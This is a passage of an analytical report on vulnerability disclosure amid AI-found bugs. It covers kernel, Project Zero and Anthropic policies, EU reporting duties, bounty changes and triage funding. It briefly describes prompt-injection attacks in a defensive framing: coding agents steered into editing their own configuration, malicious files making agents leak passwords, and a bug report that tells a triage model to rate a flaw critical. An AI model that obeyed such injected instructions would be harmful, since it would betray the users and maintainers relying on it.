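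Nobody in the discussion gave a measured rate of rediscovery. The kernel's security team reports that several researchers often send the same AI-found bug on the same day, and Anthropic has seen rediscovery rise as models improved. But in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, ROI AI (2026), a commercial bug reporter, said it had sent OpenStack about a dozen issues and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer (2026) replied there that many maintainers have probably stopped answering bad reports, so the lack of duplicate notices proves little.

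Both accounts may be accurate, since easy flaws in famous programs will attract many finders and obscure ones may stay hidden for years. Bachmeyer's suggestion allows for both cases, since a duplicate report could be the signal to drop the embargo and hurry. A duplicate report is a better guide than the use of AI alone, though the second person to find a flaw may be an attacker, who won't report it.

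Secrecy also causes problems. Stanley described a process so overloaded that embargoes were being broken by accident before the fixes were ready. Some developers relied so heavily on language models that they resisted being told not to use them on secret flaws. Many more people could help if he published reports as soon as they arrived. For now, he decided to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes.

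### The Linux kernel's rule for AI-found bugs

The Linux kernel's maintainers went further. On 6 May Linus Torvalds, the project's leader, proposed a rule that any security bug found with AI be treated as public. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, agreed two days later, after what he described as two months of duplicate reports. The same day, Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, offered the wording that the project adopted.

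The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public. The finder should describe the bug openly but share the reproducer, a program or set of steps that triggers it, only with maintainers who ask. An earlier version already allowed public reports of flaws that anyone could find with a common scanning tool. The new rule treats language models as tools of this kind.

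Torvalds explained the change in his release announcement of 17 May, quoted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026). He wrote that the private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", and that people on it spent their time forwarding reports or pointing out that someone had already fixed the bug. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* notes that finders cannot see what others have sent to a private list, which makes the problem worse. On a public list, a careful finder can check for earlier reports first and save the maintainers the work.

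In the kernel discussion, Peisach (2026, *Documentation*) accepted that anyone could in theory find such a bug, but objected that publishing it draws many people's attention to something few had noticed. His example was Dirty Frag, a kernel flaw that its finders published, with its own website, after the embargo had reportedly broken and before a patch or CVE existed. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a body of code contains a finite number of bugs.

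Kroah-Hartman had based his case partly on the claim that all modern models learn from their own output, which makes the data public. Stanley's colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that this happens within the length of an embargo. The duplicate reports are much stronger evidence. They are enough to show that secrecy was taking up a lot of the kernel team's time, but not how often attackers also found the flaws.

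Withholding the reproducer is meant to answer objections like Peisach's, because an attacker who reads the report still has to work out how to trigger the bug. But according to the same documentation, AI tools can often generate reproducers. The precaution may delay a skilled attacker by hours, and it probably protects more against people who only copy others' attacks.

The private route remains for flaws that were found without AI, threaten many users and are easy to exploit. Finders who are unsure should still report privately. Even for private reports, the team delays a finished fix by at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. These periods begin when the release process starts, so unlike a 90-day deadline, they don't limit how long the repair takes.

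The rule suits a project with hundreds of maintainers who read public lists every day. In a small tool server, the same one or two people have to fix a flaw whether or not it is published, and publishing it lets attackers read about it before it is fixed.

### Fixed deadlines

Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, is the best-known defender of fixed disclosure deadlines. Project Zero (2019) counted 1,927 issues since February 2015. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. Only 60, about 3%, became public without a patch. But many of the vendors were large companies with paid security staff.

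In July 2025 Project Zero added an early public notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor and product and give the report date and the deadline, but no details of the flaw (Willis 2025). Customers could then ask the vendor what it was doing. Schneier (2025) had mixed feelings about the change in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*. When the product is as large as an operating system, the notice puts pressure on the vendor while revealing little about where the flaw is. But if the product is a 500-line tool server, an attacker with a good model would know almost exactly where to look.

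By November 2026 the team no longer thought its policy was adequate. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team was finding several flaws a week in products where it had once found a few a year, and could hardly keep up with negotiations over whether each was fixed or deserved extra time. The old policy gave vendors 90 days to release a patch, then withheld the details for another 30 so that users could install it. Silvanovich argues that the 30 days now give users a false sense of secrecy, because an attacker can use a language model to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately.

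On 13 November Silvanovich announced a new policy and urged vendors to repair flaws faster and deliver the updates sooner. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, vendors already had only seven days, plus a three-day grace period, to patch a flaw that attackers were using. If they patched it in time, the team still withheld the details for 30 days after the patch.

A fixed deadline works even when a maintainer never answers. HiddenLayer reported the Windsurf flaw on 1 August 2025 and published it on 17 October. A 90-day deadline would have meant publishing on 30 October, and a 30-day deadline on 31 August. The shorter deadline would have alerted both users and attackers almost seven weeks earlier. Users who read security news could have stopped opening unfamiliar files, but other users would have been worse off.

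Deadlines work less well when a flaw has no clean fix. A vendor cannot remove prompt injection from a language model, however long the deadline. It can use the time to close one route of attack, such as the automatic loading of images, and users can learn from the publication which permissions to withdraw. But a vendor under a deadline may also choose a narrow patch that blocks the finder's demonstration without changing the design. If the fix requires changing a shared protocol, 30 days may not be enough even to agree on the change.

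### Reports as ordinary bugs

Filippo Valsorda used to lead the security team of Go, a programming language, and still helps maintain it. He taught new team members that open-source maintainers owe nothing to people who report ordinary bugs, but owe a prompt reply and public credit to people who report vulnerabilities. His reason was that these people had given the project a rare insight and kept it confidential.

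On 23 June, Valsorda (2026) argued in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that neither half of the bargain still holds. Maintainers can run a language model on their own code, so a finder's insight is no longer rare. Attackers can do the same, so a finder's silence gives less protection. The scarce skill is judging which possible flaws are real, and a stranger can't help with that unless the maintainers already have reason to trust them. He sees about as many useful findings in a security inbox as in the raw output of a model. He concludes that projects should put their effort into triage, quick repairs and prevention. He was speaking for himself, not for the Go team.

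He thinks attackers probably have as much difficulty as defenders in telling real flaws from false ones, a premise that supports secrecy more than he allows. If they do, publishing a flaw that a maintainer has confirmed saves attackers the work of checking it. An attacker with 500 possible flaws in an agent framework learns which one to work on first. This is a reason to keep confirmed flaws secret until the fix is out, even if they are already on the attacker's list.

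The argument is stronger on what maintainers owe finders. A volunteer who gets ten reports a day can't reply personally to each one, and a finder who spent a dollar on a report has a weak claim to several hours of the volunteer's time. Valsorda's position also depends on maintainers searching their own code. Go has professional maintainers, some of whom companies pay on retainer. A hobbyist may never scan their project, and an outside report may still be the only warning its users get.

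If such a maintainer is also unresponsive, this approach leaves the finder to publish alone or give up. Finders can also object to a project's choice, as ROI AI did after OpenStack made one of its reports public. ROI AI wrote that it would not have sent the report had it known. It added that it was using language models to search public bug reports and code reviews for details that engineers had carelessly revealed, and that openness made this easier. The complaint comes from a company with services to sell, but finders who want secrecy can indeed stay silent or sell undisclosed flaws.

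Public discussion is more useful for flaws without a clean fix. According to the kernel's documentation, a small closed group is less likely to produce the best fix because it may overlook legitimate uses and cannot test widely. A decision about which files a coding agent may edit affects thousands of workflows that no maintainer has seen. Public discussion would reveal those workflows before a hurried change broke them. Users would be exposed during the discussion, but with a design flaw of this kind they often are anyway.

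### National coordination and faster repair

On 1 June, Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, pointed to an article by Melissa Hathaway, a specialist in US cyber policy. She argues that AI is exposing flaws the software industry built up over decades by releasing products quickly and putting off security work. In her view, individual finders and vendors can't deal with these flaws case by case. She calls for governments, vendors, operators of critical infrastructure and emergency response teams to coordinate patching, and for sustained investment in tools that repair flaws automatically.

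This comes closest to addressing the bottleneck that curl and OpenClaw ran into, since it would add people and tools rather than only change a deadline. Several of Schneier's readers were unconvinced. One found little in the article that would resolve the problem and wanted companies to prevent such flaws instead. Another asked how Hathaway had arrived at a window of 12 to 24 months for repairs. A third pointed out that automatic repair tools were not readily available. The tools that Ma and colleagues tested on flaws involving language models mostly produced faulty patches.

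If a maintainer doesn't respond, a national coordinator might find their colleague or employer even when the person who found the flaw, working alone, could not. But it still could not merge a fix into somebody else's project. For an abandoned agent framework, it could pay someone to publish a repaired copy, but every user would then have to learn of the copy and switch to it.

Coordination would help most with a flaw that many products share. If coding agents from ten vendors can all be steered into editing their own configuration files, one body could bring the vendors together to agree on a safeguard and set a common date for releasing it. Without coordination, the first vendor to publish a fix would reveal the flaw in the other nine vendors' agents. But coordination also means that more people know about the flaw for longer, which makes a leak more likely.

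### Flowise and Langflow

All these arguments concern the time before a fix exists. In Flowise, a program for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen, most of the known delay came after the fix. One block let users enter the settings for a tool server, and Flowise ran that text as code, which let attackers take over the machine. The project fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6, and CVE-2025-59528 became public in September 2025. VulnCheck reported the first known attacks in early April 2026.

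| Date | Event | What a user could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2025 | The flaw is still secret | Nothing specific |
| September 2025 | Version 3.0.6 and the CVE are public | Install the fixed version |
| September 2025 to April 2026 | No publicly known attacks | Install the fixed version |
| Early April 2026 | First known attacks | Install it and look for signs of a break-in |

Anyone attacked through this flaw in April had already had more than six months to install the fix. Cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 could have given them at most two more months. The harm came from the delay in installing the fix. Attackers may have used the flaw unnoticed before April, in which case the earlier victims had less time to install the fix, but the harm still came from not having installed it.

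This also qualifies Silvanovich's assumption that attackers need no time to exploit a patch. That is prudent for a vendor deciding how quickly to deliver updates. But in the Flowise case, the public record shows that users had a long time to update safely, and a warning that reached them in October would have been early enough. An agent builder installed on a company server may go months without an update because nobody there is responsible for updating it.

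A flaw in Langflow, a similar program, comes closer to having no clean fix. CVE-2025-34291, published in December 2025, describes how a malicious web page could use a visitor's Langflow login to send commands to the program. This worked because Langflow accepted requests from any website and the browser sent its login cookie with them. The attacker could then run code through a Langflow function designed to run code. Langflow can restrict which websites may send requests, but it can't remove the code function without removing a reason to use the product. A short deadline is therefore reasonable for restricting requests but wouldn't help with the code function.

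### Thousands of findings from AI laboratories

Anthropic searches open-source code with its own models and publishes running totals. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
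| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic sent no more. Fewer patches will be needed than that, because some reports will turn out to be wrong or outside the project's threat model. Many of the newest reports had also arrived only days before the count.

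Recent reports don't explain the whole gap. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws in the May total of 1,596, 967 of those flaws would still have been unpatched more than five months later. Some of them may since have been removed from the count. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company discovered in the autumn that many of its reported findings duplicated one another, and it stopped counting the duplicates. Separate finders will also report the same bug more than once, since even a single laboratory can do so without noticing.

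The models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Maintainers would confirm a smaller share, because the firms also count real bugs that someone had already reported or that the project won't fix. curl's maintainers, for example, classed most of the findings from Anthropic's scanner as ordinary bugs.

Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the findings that went through the firms. It sent another 3,225 directly, without the same independent check and sometimes at the maintainers' request. Many confirmed flaws were therefore waiting inside Anthropic or its partners. The company attributes the delay to limited capacity. In May, its *Glasswing initial update* had already named the human work of triage, reporting and patching as the bottleneck.

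Waiting creates a risk that the counts don't measure. While a confirmed flaw stays in Anthropic's queue, its maintainer cannot fix it and no deadline is running, yet anyone with a comparable model may find it. If Anthropic sent everything at once, the reports would wait even longer in the maintainers' inboxes. Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings, which is considerate to the maintainers but doesn't help users until the report arrives.

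Anthropic publishes fingerprints of many findings before it reveals them. Each fingerprint is a short code calculated from the full description, and nobody can work out the description from the code. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that the company has not altered the text. The fingerprints do not help maintainers spot duplicates, because descriptions of the same bug in different words produce entirely different codes.

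On 16 November Anthropic shortened its 90-day deadline. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons: models can now help write fixes, and a bug found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. The new periods apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027.

| | Project Zero's 90+30 policy | Anthropic's policy from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
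| Deadline | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |
| If attackers already use the flaw | 7 days, with a grace period of 3 | 7 days, with a possible extension of 7 |
| Extra wait for technical details after a patch | 30 days | Usually 30 days |

Project Zero and Anthropic now disagree about whether to wait after a patch before publishing details. Project Zero now considers the wait pointless because attackers can read the patch. Anthropic has cut its wait from 45 days to 30 but still wants to give users time to update. The Flowise dates suggest that some attackers are slow, which favours waiting. But waiting also withholds details that a company might need to check whether it has already been attacked. GitHub's typical review took about six weeks in September, so 30 days could pass before Dependabot alerted anyone to the patch.

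Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not replied after 15 days, and it publishes when the deadline expires. It usually accepts the maintainer's severity rating. That rating determines whether the maintainer gets 30 or 45 days, so a maintainer can gain two weeks by rating a flaw medium, although the more common error has been finders rating flaws too severely.

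Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable with the vendor when fixing a flaw requires a change to a shared specification, or when the software is hard to update. That is sensible for a protocol such as MCP, because many products would have to change together. Anthropic also maintains MCP's software library, and the policy covers only flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software or in open-source code. The deadlines don't apply when an outsider reports a design flaw in an Anthropic product.

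So far the company has not strictly enforced its own deadlines. In November it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity reports were still unpublished after the 90-day limit, and it gave the affected maintainers another 30 days. The extension spared users a sudden release of unpatched flaws, but maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without consequences may not hurry to meet the next.

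The publication deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed. Kovacs (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, that OSS Scanner sends such findings to projects that have asked for them. Maintainers get them sooner and do the triage themselves. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that DeepMind and Project Zero develop together to find flaws, joined Project Zero's trial of early public notices.

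### Reporting duties in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to notify the authorities by set deadlines once they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products. Manufacturers include companies that market software commercially, even if users pay nothing. They report through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

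A vendor that learns attackers are using a flaw in its coding assistant must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning this. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or another remedy becomes available. The vendor must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

The duty does not cover a reported flaw that nobody is known to have attacked. This alone would exclude nearly all the reports that curl, OpenClaw and Anthropic's dashboard have counted. The Act's reporting rule also does not set a deadline for the fix or require the vendor to publish technical details, so an embargo can continue after the authorities know. The national team may delay passing the information to its counterparts in other countries if sharing it more widely would be dangerous.

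A volunteer who publishes an agent framework without making a business of it is not a manufacturer and has no duty to report. A company that builds a paid product on the framework does have that duty for its product. The company may learn of an attack days before the volunteer does. From December 2027, manufacturers that find a flaw in a component must also report it to whoever maintains the component and share the code for any fix they have written. Volunteers could then receive more reports, though some would include a working fix.

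The Act has a separate category for open-source software stewards, organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use. The foundation behind OpenClaw may well be one. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. They have to report exploited flaws only to the extent that they help develop the software, and authorities cannot fine them for breaking the Act.

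A commercial vendor that doesn't respond to reports now risks a penalty if it hides a known attack, a threat that finders could not make by setting a deadline. Nothing changes for volunteers who don't respond. If the flaw has no clean fix, the vendor can instead describe a precaution, such as switching off a tool, and its customers at least learn that attackers are using the flaw.

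## March to December 2026: changing rewards and paying for triage and fixes

Deadlines and legal duties do not give maintainers more time. During 2026, several organisations that pay for security work changed what they paid for and what proof they required. Some also provided money or tools for triage and repair. Most of the evidence comes from browsers, phones and ordinary open-source projects, so it applies to agent software only by inference.

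### A fund that paid only for fixed flaws

The Internet Bug Bounty, which had financed curl's rewards, stopped accepting new submissions on 27 March 2026. The fund was paid for by software companies and had awarded more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, said that AI-assisted research was uncovering more flaws, faster, and that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. It promised to process the submissions it already had.

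Curl had ended its bounty for a different reason, which was that it received too many invalid reports. The Internet Bug Bounty hardly had that problem, because it paid only after a project had confirmed the flaw, fixed it and published an advisory or CVE. Valid reports were harder for the fund to handle, since each one gave the finder a reason to look for another while the maintainers were still fixing the first.

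The fund had tried to pay for both kinds of work by giving 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project. The project's share of a $1,000 reward was $200, enough for five hours of work at the $40 an hour used in earlier examples. OpenSSF estimates that triaging one report takes two to eight hours, so the project's share could run out before anyone started on the fix.

Node.js lost its bounty because of the pause. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project had offered rewards through the fund since 2016 and has no budget of its own for them. Node.js still accepts and triages reports on HackerOne. But HackerOne reserves its identity checks and waiting period for programmes that pay, so Node.js also lost both protections unless HackerOne made an exception.

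### Lower prices for easy flaws

In spring 2026 Google lowered rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser and raised them for its Android operating system. The base reward for a Chrome memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it should not, is now $500, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. Google pays more if an attacker can easily reach and exploit the flaw. Some Chrome rewards are a tenth of what they were, though a complete attack on the browser still earns up to $250,000.

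Google raised its top Android rewards by half. An attack that gains lasting control of the security chip in a Pixel phone without any action by the user now earns up to $1.5 million instead of $1 million. Google said it was prioritizing flaws that are harder for AI tools to find.

The cut in rewards stops Google from paying thousands of dollars for flaws its own tools could find. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that one of Google's internal agents has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws in the company's web applications. These flaws let an attacker run code in another person's browser. Lower rewards do not keep out machine-written guesses, however, as the earlier invented example showed.

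People who search for flaws by hand may lose the most from Chrome's new rewards. If finding a flaw takes 40 hours at $40 an hour, the search costs $1,600, and the base reward covers less than a third of that. These people can switch to harder targets, but beginners often learn on the easier ones.

Google paid finders $17.1 million in 2025, up from $11.8 million in 2024, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*, and it expected the total to rise again in 2026. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) describes a similar change to its Firefox programme, which now favours original research over findings that existing tools or Mozilla's own checks already produce.

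GitHub split its bug bounty programme for flaws in its own platform into two tiers. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that GitHub cut its public rewards by at least half at every severity level from 27 July. Finders with a good record can join an invitation-only tier that pays much more. The table combines the rewards and entry conditions from GitHub (2026) with a calculation of how much less a newcomer earns while qualifying.

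| Severity | Public reward | Invited finders | Valid findings needed to qualify | Income given up while qualifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 | $5,250 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 | $22,000 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $30,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 | At least $20,000 |

The difference works like an entry fee that only people who find real flaws pay, so somebody who sends a hundred bad guesses loses nothing. GitHub instead relies on a minimum Signal score to deter guesses, and finders who don't meet it get up to four initial submissions.

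Ken Munro, of the security company Pen Test Partners, would change what counts as one finding. In *AI noise and the effect it’s having on vulnerability disclosure programs* (Munro, 2026), he contrasts paying half a million dollars for a thousand near-identical flaws with paying $10,000 to learn that a product has input-checking failures throughout. For OpenClaw, this approach would reward one report about changeable usernames on all its messaging platforms more than a separate report for each platform. The programme would have to decide which flaws share a cause, and that can take as much work as triaging them separately.

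Munro also suggests excluding AI-driven findings altogether. But recipients often can't tell how a finder discovered a flaw, and by late 2026 a strict ban would have shut out almost everyone who reported to curl.

### Google asks for proof, then stops taking reports

Google's open-source bounty covers software that Google publishes, such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. In March 2026 Google complained of a surge in AI-generated reports. Some contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Others described real coding mistakes that an attacker could not reach or could do little harm with.

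The Google rule quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) required better proof, although the article describes Google's response as a refusal of AI-generated submissions. The rule applied to reports of memory corruption in the two highest of four project tiers. A finder had to reproduce the problem through OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs unusual inputs to make them fail, or point to a patch that the project's maintainers had already merged.

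| From | Two highest tiers | Two lowest tiers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Memory corruption needs a reproduction or a merged patch | Existing rules |
| April 2026 | Same as March | No reward or credit for flaws in the software itself |
| 1 October 2026 | No new reports of flaws in the software itself | No new reports of flaws in the software itself |

Google suspended part of its open source bounty programme in October 2026, according to *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026). Google said the suspension followed a significant rise in automated submissions, most of which were invalid. It plans to redesign this part of the programme and promises an update in the first quarter of 2027.

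Google still accepts reports about how it builds and distributes its software (its software supply chain), such as an exposed password that lets an outsider publish a false version of a package. Rewards range from $500 to $31,337. Reports sent before 1 October keep their place in the queue. Google's cloud programme may also accept reports of flaws in some open-source code that affect its cloud products.

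The suspension affects agent software less than it may appear to, because people can still report some flaws in Google's agents for a reward. Poireault (2026) notes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that Google sends flaws in open-source projects closely linked to its AI products to its AI Vulnerability Reward Program. According to SecurityWeek, that programme covers, among other things, attacks that change a victim's data or leak sensitive information without the user's approval.

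### Why better proof had not been enough

Google has not published how many reports were in each tier before and after the March rule, so outsiders can only infer why it fell short. The rule covered only memory corruption, while the suspended category also included HTML sanitizers that let dangerous code through and insecure examples in documentation. An OSS-Fuzz reproduction would prove little about an insecure documentation example.

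Requiring proof also doesn't stop people from sending reports without it. Google's website listed rewards of up to $7,500 for flaws in its open-source software. If a machine-written report costs $1, a guess with a one-in-5,000 chance of winning the top reward earns $1.50 on average. A person who automates the whole process may never read the rules, and the programme still has to reject each report.

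Demonstrations of a flaw can also be false. CNCF has received some that did not compile, and others that attacked a copy of the code written by the model instead of the real program. A maintainer may need hours to notice the difference. An OSS-Fuzz reproduction avoids much of this work, because an existing test program runs the real code on the finder's input. Few other kinds of flaw can be tested so easily and reliably.

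Accepting a merged patch as proof shifts triage from Google's bounty team to the project's maintainers, who check the problem and the repair before merging. In open-source software, the merged patch may also reveal the flaw before users can install a fixed release.

For agent software, programmes would need a different test. An AI vendor could place a fake password on an isolated machine, give the agent the finder's malicious file, and check whether the password leaves the machine. The vendor would have to repeat the test several times, because such attacks do not always work. This test would work for data leaks, but it would not show whether the vendor considers the behavior a flaw.

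Google's October statement seems to conflict with curl's experience of almost no obvious junk reports since spring. Google may have been describing only automated submissions, while nearly all of curl's reports by then came from people using better tools. Google's "not valid" category may also have included real bugs without a security impact, and it had already complained about reports of such bugs in March. The two programmes could have received similar reports and described them differently.

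Google was under pressure from more than invalid reports. GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, says that AI-found vulnerabilities from inside and outside the company have left Google "completely overwhelmed" and affected how it handles Android fixes. GrapheneOS is an outside observer with an interest in faster patches, but its account fits HackerOne's reason for pausing the Internet Bug Bounty.

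### What an entry fee would change

None of these programmes charges finders to submit a report, and curl had decided against doing so. A fee is still worth considering because, unlike a lower bounty, it can make submitting guesses unprofitable without discouraging careful finders.

Suppose a programme charges a fee *f* and returns it if the report is valid. In the notation of the earlier formula, leaving out points and credit, the finder gains on average

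*pB* − (1 − *p*)*f* − *c*

With a $500 bounty, a guess that costs $1 to write and has a 5% chance of success loses money on average once the fee *f* exceeds about $25. A careful finder with $200 in costs and a 50% chance of success keeps reporting until the fee reaches $100. Any fee between those amounts would remove the guesses and keep the careful reports, at least among people who care only about money and know their chances.

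A fee in that range would not cover the cost of triage. At $40 an hour, a $30 fee pays for 45 minutes of work, but OpenSSF estimates that one report takes at least two hours, or $80. If the programme instead charged every finder a nonrefundable $80, the careful finder, who expects to gain only $50, would stop reporting.

Even a small fee excludes people for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Thirty dollars may be a few minutes' pay for a consultant in California but several days' wages for a student elsewhere. Some finders have no payment card that works abroad, and others report flaws as a favour and would resent being charged. An AI laboratory or a security company would hardly notice the cost.

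Fees would be a particular problem for agent software because vendors disagree about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. A finder could demonstrate a working attack and still lose the fee, and the vendor would have a small financial reason to reject the report. An independent judge could settle such disputes but would cost far more than $30 a case.

A returnable fee also doesn't help with the more recent problem of too many valid reports. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic. If maintainers confirmed reports at the same rate, a laboratory that sent 100 would get 94 fees back, and the project would have 94 flaws to fix.

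### Paying for the patch instead

Google suggests its Patch Rewards Program as an alternative to the suspended bounty. The program pays between $100 and $15,000 for security improvements to open-source projects, provided the patch has stayed in the project for a month without being reverted. Google also encourages people who find Android vulnerabilities to include a proposed patch in most reports, and CNCF asks finders to test a suggested fix before sending it.

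This gives finders a reason to do some of the work that maintainers would otherwise do. A finder who has to produce a working change learns more about the code and is less likely to make up a function. Google pays the reward, but the maintainer still has to review the patch, and the published terms include no payment for that review.

The one-month condition is more likely to catch a patch that breaks a feature than one that leaves the flaw exploitable. Users will probably complain about a broken feature and the maintainer will remove the patch, but nobody may notice within a month that the flaw is still exploitable. Most of the automated patches that Ma and colleagues tested had one of these two defects, so a payment rule that detects only broken features would reward some ineffective patches.

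Patch rewards exclude people who can break a program but cannot repair it to the project's standards. They also don't work where maintainers refuse outside changes. Segal and colleagues list several projects with restrictive policies. The Ladybird web browser project accepts code changes only from maintainers, and tldraw, which makes drawing software, reportedly closes outside proposals automatically. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, ask contributors to link each change to an issue they have already accepted, which is awkward when the flaw must stay secret.

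These policies make sense for a busy project. AI can write a change in minutes, but a maintainer has to understand what it does and judge whether it fits the design. A reward that attracts a hundred patches could therefore create another queue, because only trusted people can review them.

Google also offers patches for flaws it finds itself. When OSS-Fuzz detects a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, Google can attach a fix from its AI tool CodeMender to the report. During the trial phase, Google's engineers review each patch before the maintainers see it, and projects can opt out. Google thus pays for a check that volunteers would otherwise do, but this helps few agent frameworks, because many use Python or TypeScript, where such flaws are uncommon.

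HackerOne has joined a similar effort called Patch the Planet, which combines AI-assisted research with human validation and offers verified fixes to open-source maintainers. Whether a maintainer can trust a fix depends on who verified it and how. An outside expert can confirm that the fix stops an attack, but may not know whether it breaks an unusual feature that thousands of users rely on.

### Money and machines for triage

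In March 2026, the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, secured $12.5 million from Google, Anthropic, AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to daily.dev, the security organisations Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF manage the money, which is meant to give maintainers AI tools for processing the surge of reports. It is not publicly clear what the money had paid for by December.

The $12.5 million is a large sum for open-source security but small compared with the cost of the work. In most of May, GitHub's users sent more than 3,000 private reports a week. By the OpenSSF estimate, triaging 3,000 reports would take 6,000 to 24,000 hours, which would cost $240,000 to $960,000 a week at $40 an hour. At that rate, the whole $12.5 million would pay for between three months and a year of triage, with nothing left for repairs.

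Tools could let the same money cover more work. HackerOne gives qualifying open-source projects free access to its platform, including AI-assisted triage. CNCF recommends that maintainers start with a quick check, giving an AI model the report and the project's threat model and asking which protections the flaw would break. The second step is to reproduce the attack. CNCF warns maintainers to choose the AI model's provider carefully, because the reports may describe flaws that are not yet public.

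A filter's benefit depends on the reports people send. In a hypothetical case, a model might reject 80% of invalid reports but also 5% of valid ones.

| | 5 of 100 reports valid | 60 of 100 reports valid |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid reports rejected | 76 | 32 |
| Valid reports rejected | 0.25 on average | 3 |
| Reports left for people | About 24 | 65 |

As reports improve, the same filter saves less work and wrongly rejects more reports of real flaws. Projects could use it to sort reports instead of rejecting them, so that a person eventually reads each one, but that would save less time.

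Finders whose flaw does not fit the threat model are the most likely to suffer. For example, an AI model that applied OpenClaw's policy literally would reject any attack that needs write access to the agent's memory files, while a thoughtful maintainer might realise that this exclusion is wrong. Munro says that junior analysts at bounty platforms also sometimes fail to recognise a serious flaw. He suggests letting finders report directly to the affected company, particularly when they don't want money.

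The triage tool reads text from strangers, so an attacker could submit a report containing instructions to rate the flaw as critical. A project can limit the damage by giving the tool no access to other secret reports and no power to publish, pay or close anything. A person would then have to make each of those decisions.

GitHub made that distinction for the AI research tools it gave the staff who check advisories. It has not shown how much time the tools saved, but the wait for review still grew.

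CNCF also suggests that companies release expert employees from other work or pay professional triage services. These measures cost more per report than using a model, but they address the next stage, developing and releasing fixes. CNCF reports that Kubernetes, one of its better-organised projects, was already starting to get stuck at that stage, so filtering reports faster would only bring more confirmed flaws to the same code owners.

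### Coding agents in security fixes

Coding agents could help at that stage, and maintainers have begun to use them. In their later study, Segal and colleagues looked for signs of such agents in the code changes cited by advisories GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. The study covered 7,643 projects of all kinds, so its results are not specific to agent software.

The researchers searched for four signs of AI involvement: a message crediting an AI tool, a known AI account as the change's author, a new instruction file for agents, and new agent settings. They counted an advisory only if it cited the specific change that contained one of these signs.

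This produced 498 advisories, which two of the researchers checked by hand. They removed 29 because the program had mistaken two human contributors named Devin for the coding agent Devin. Of the remaining 469, 448 cited a change that credited an agent directly. The other 21 cited a change that added only instructions or settings, which shows that a project was preparing to use an agent but not that the agent wrote the fix. Claude was the most often credited tool, with 306 advisories.

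| Period | Share of reviewed advisories with signs of a coding agent |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.05% |
| 2025 | 1.0% |
| January to June 2026 | 1.8 to 3.7% a month |
| July to September 2026 | 6.4 to 9.9% a month |

The true share is probably higher, because many programmers do not credit their tools and some projects lose the credit when they combine several changes into one. The number rose from 36 advisories in 2025 to 431 in less than nine months of 2026 and grew faster than the total number of advisories, though part of the increase could come from tools adding credits more often.

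These advisories were about as severe as others from the same months, but the types of flaw differed. Missing authentication was more than twice as common, at 4.1% compared with 1.8%. Shifat and colleagues had found that weakness to be prominent in software with language-model components, so agent projects may be overrepresented among the 469. The researchers did not classify the projects, so they cannot confirm this.

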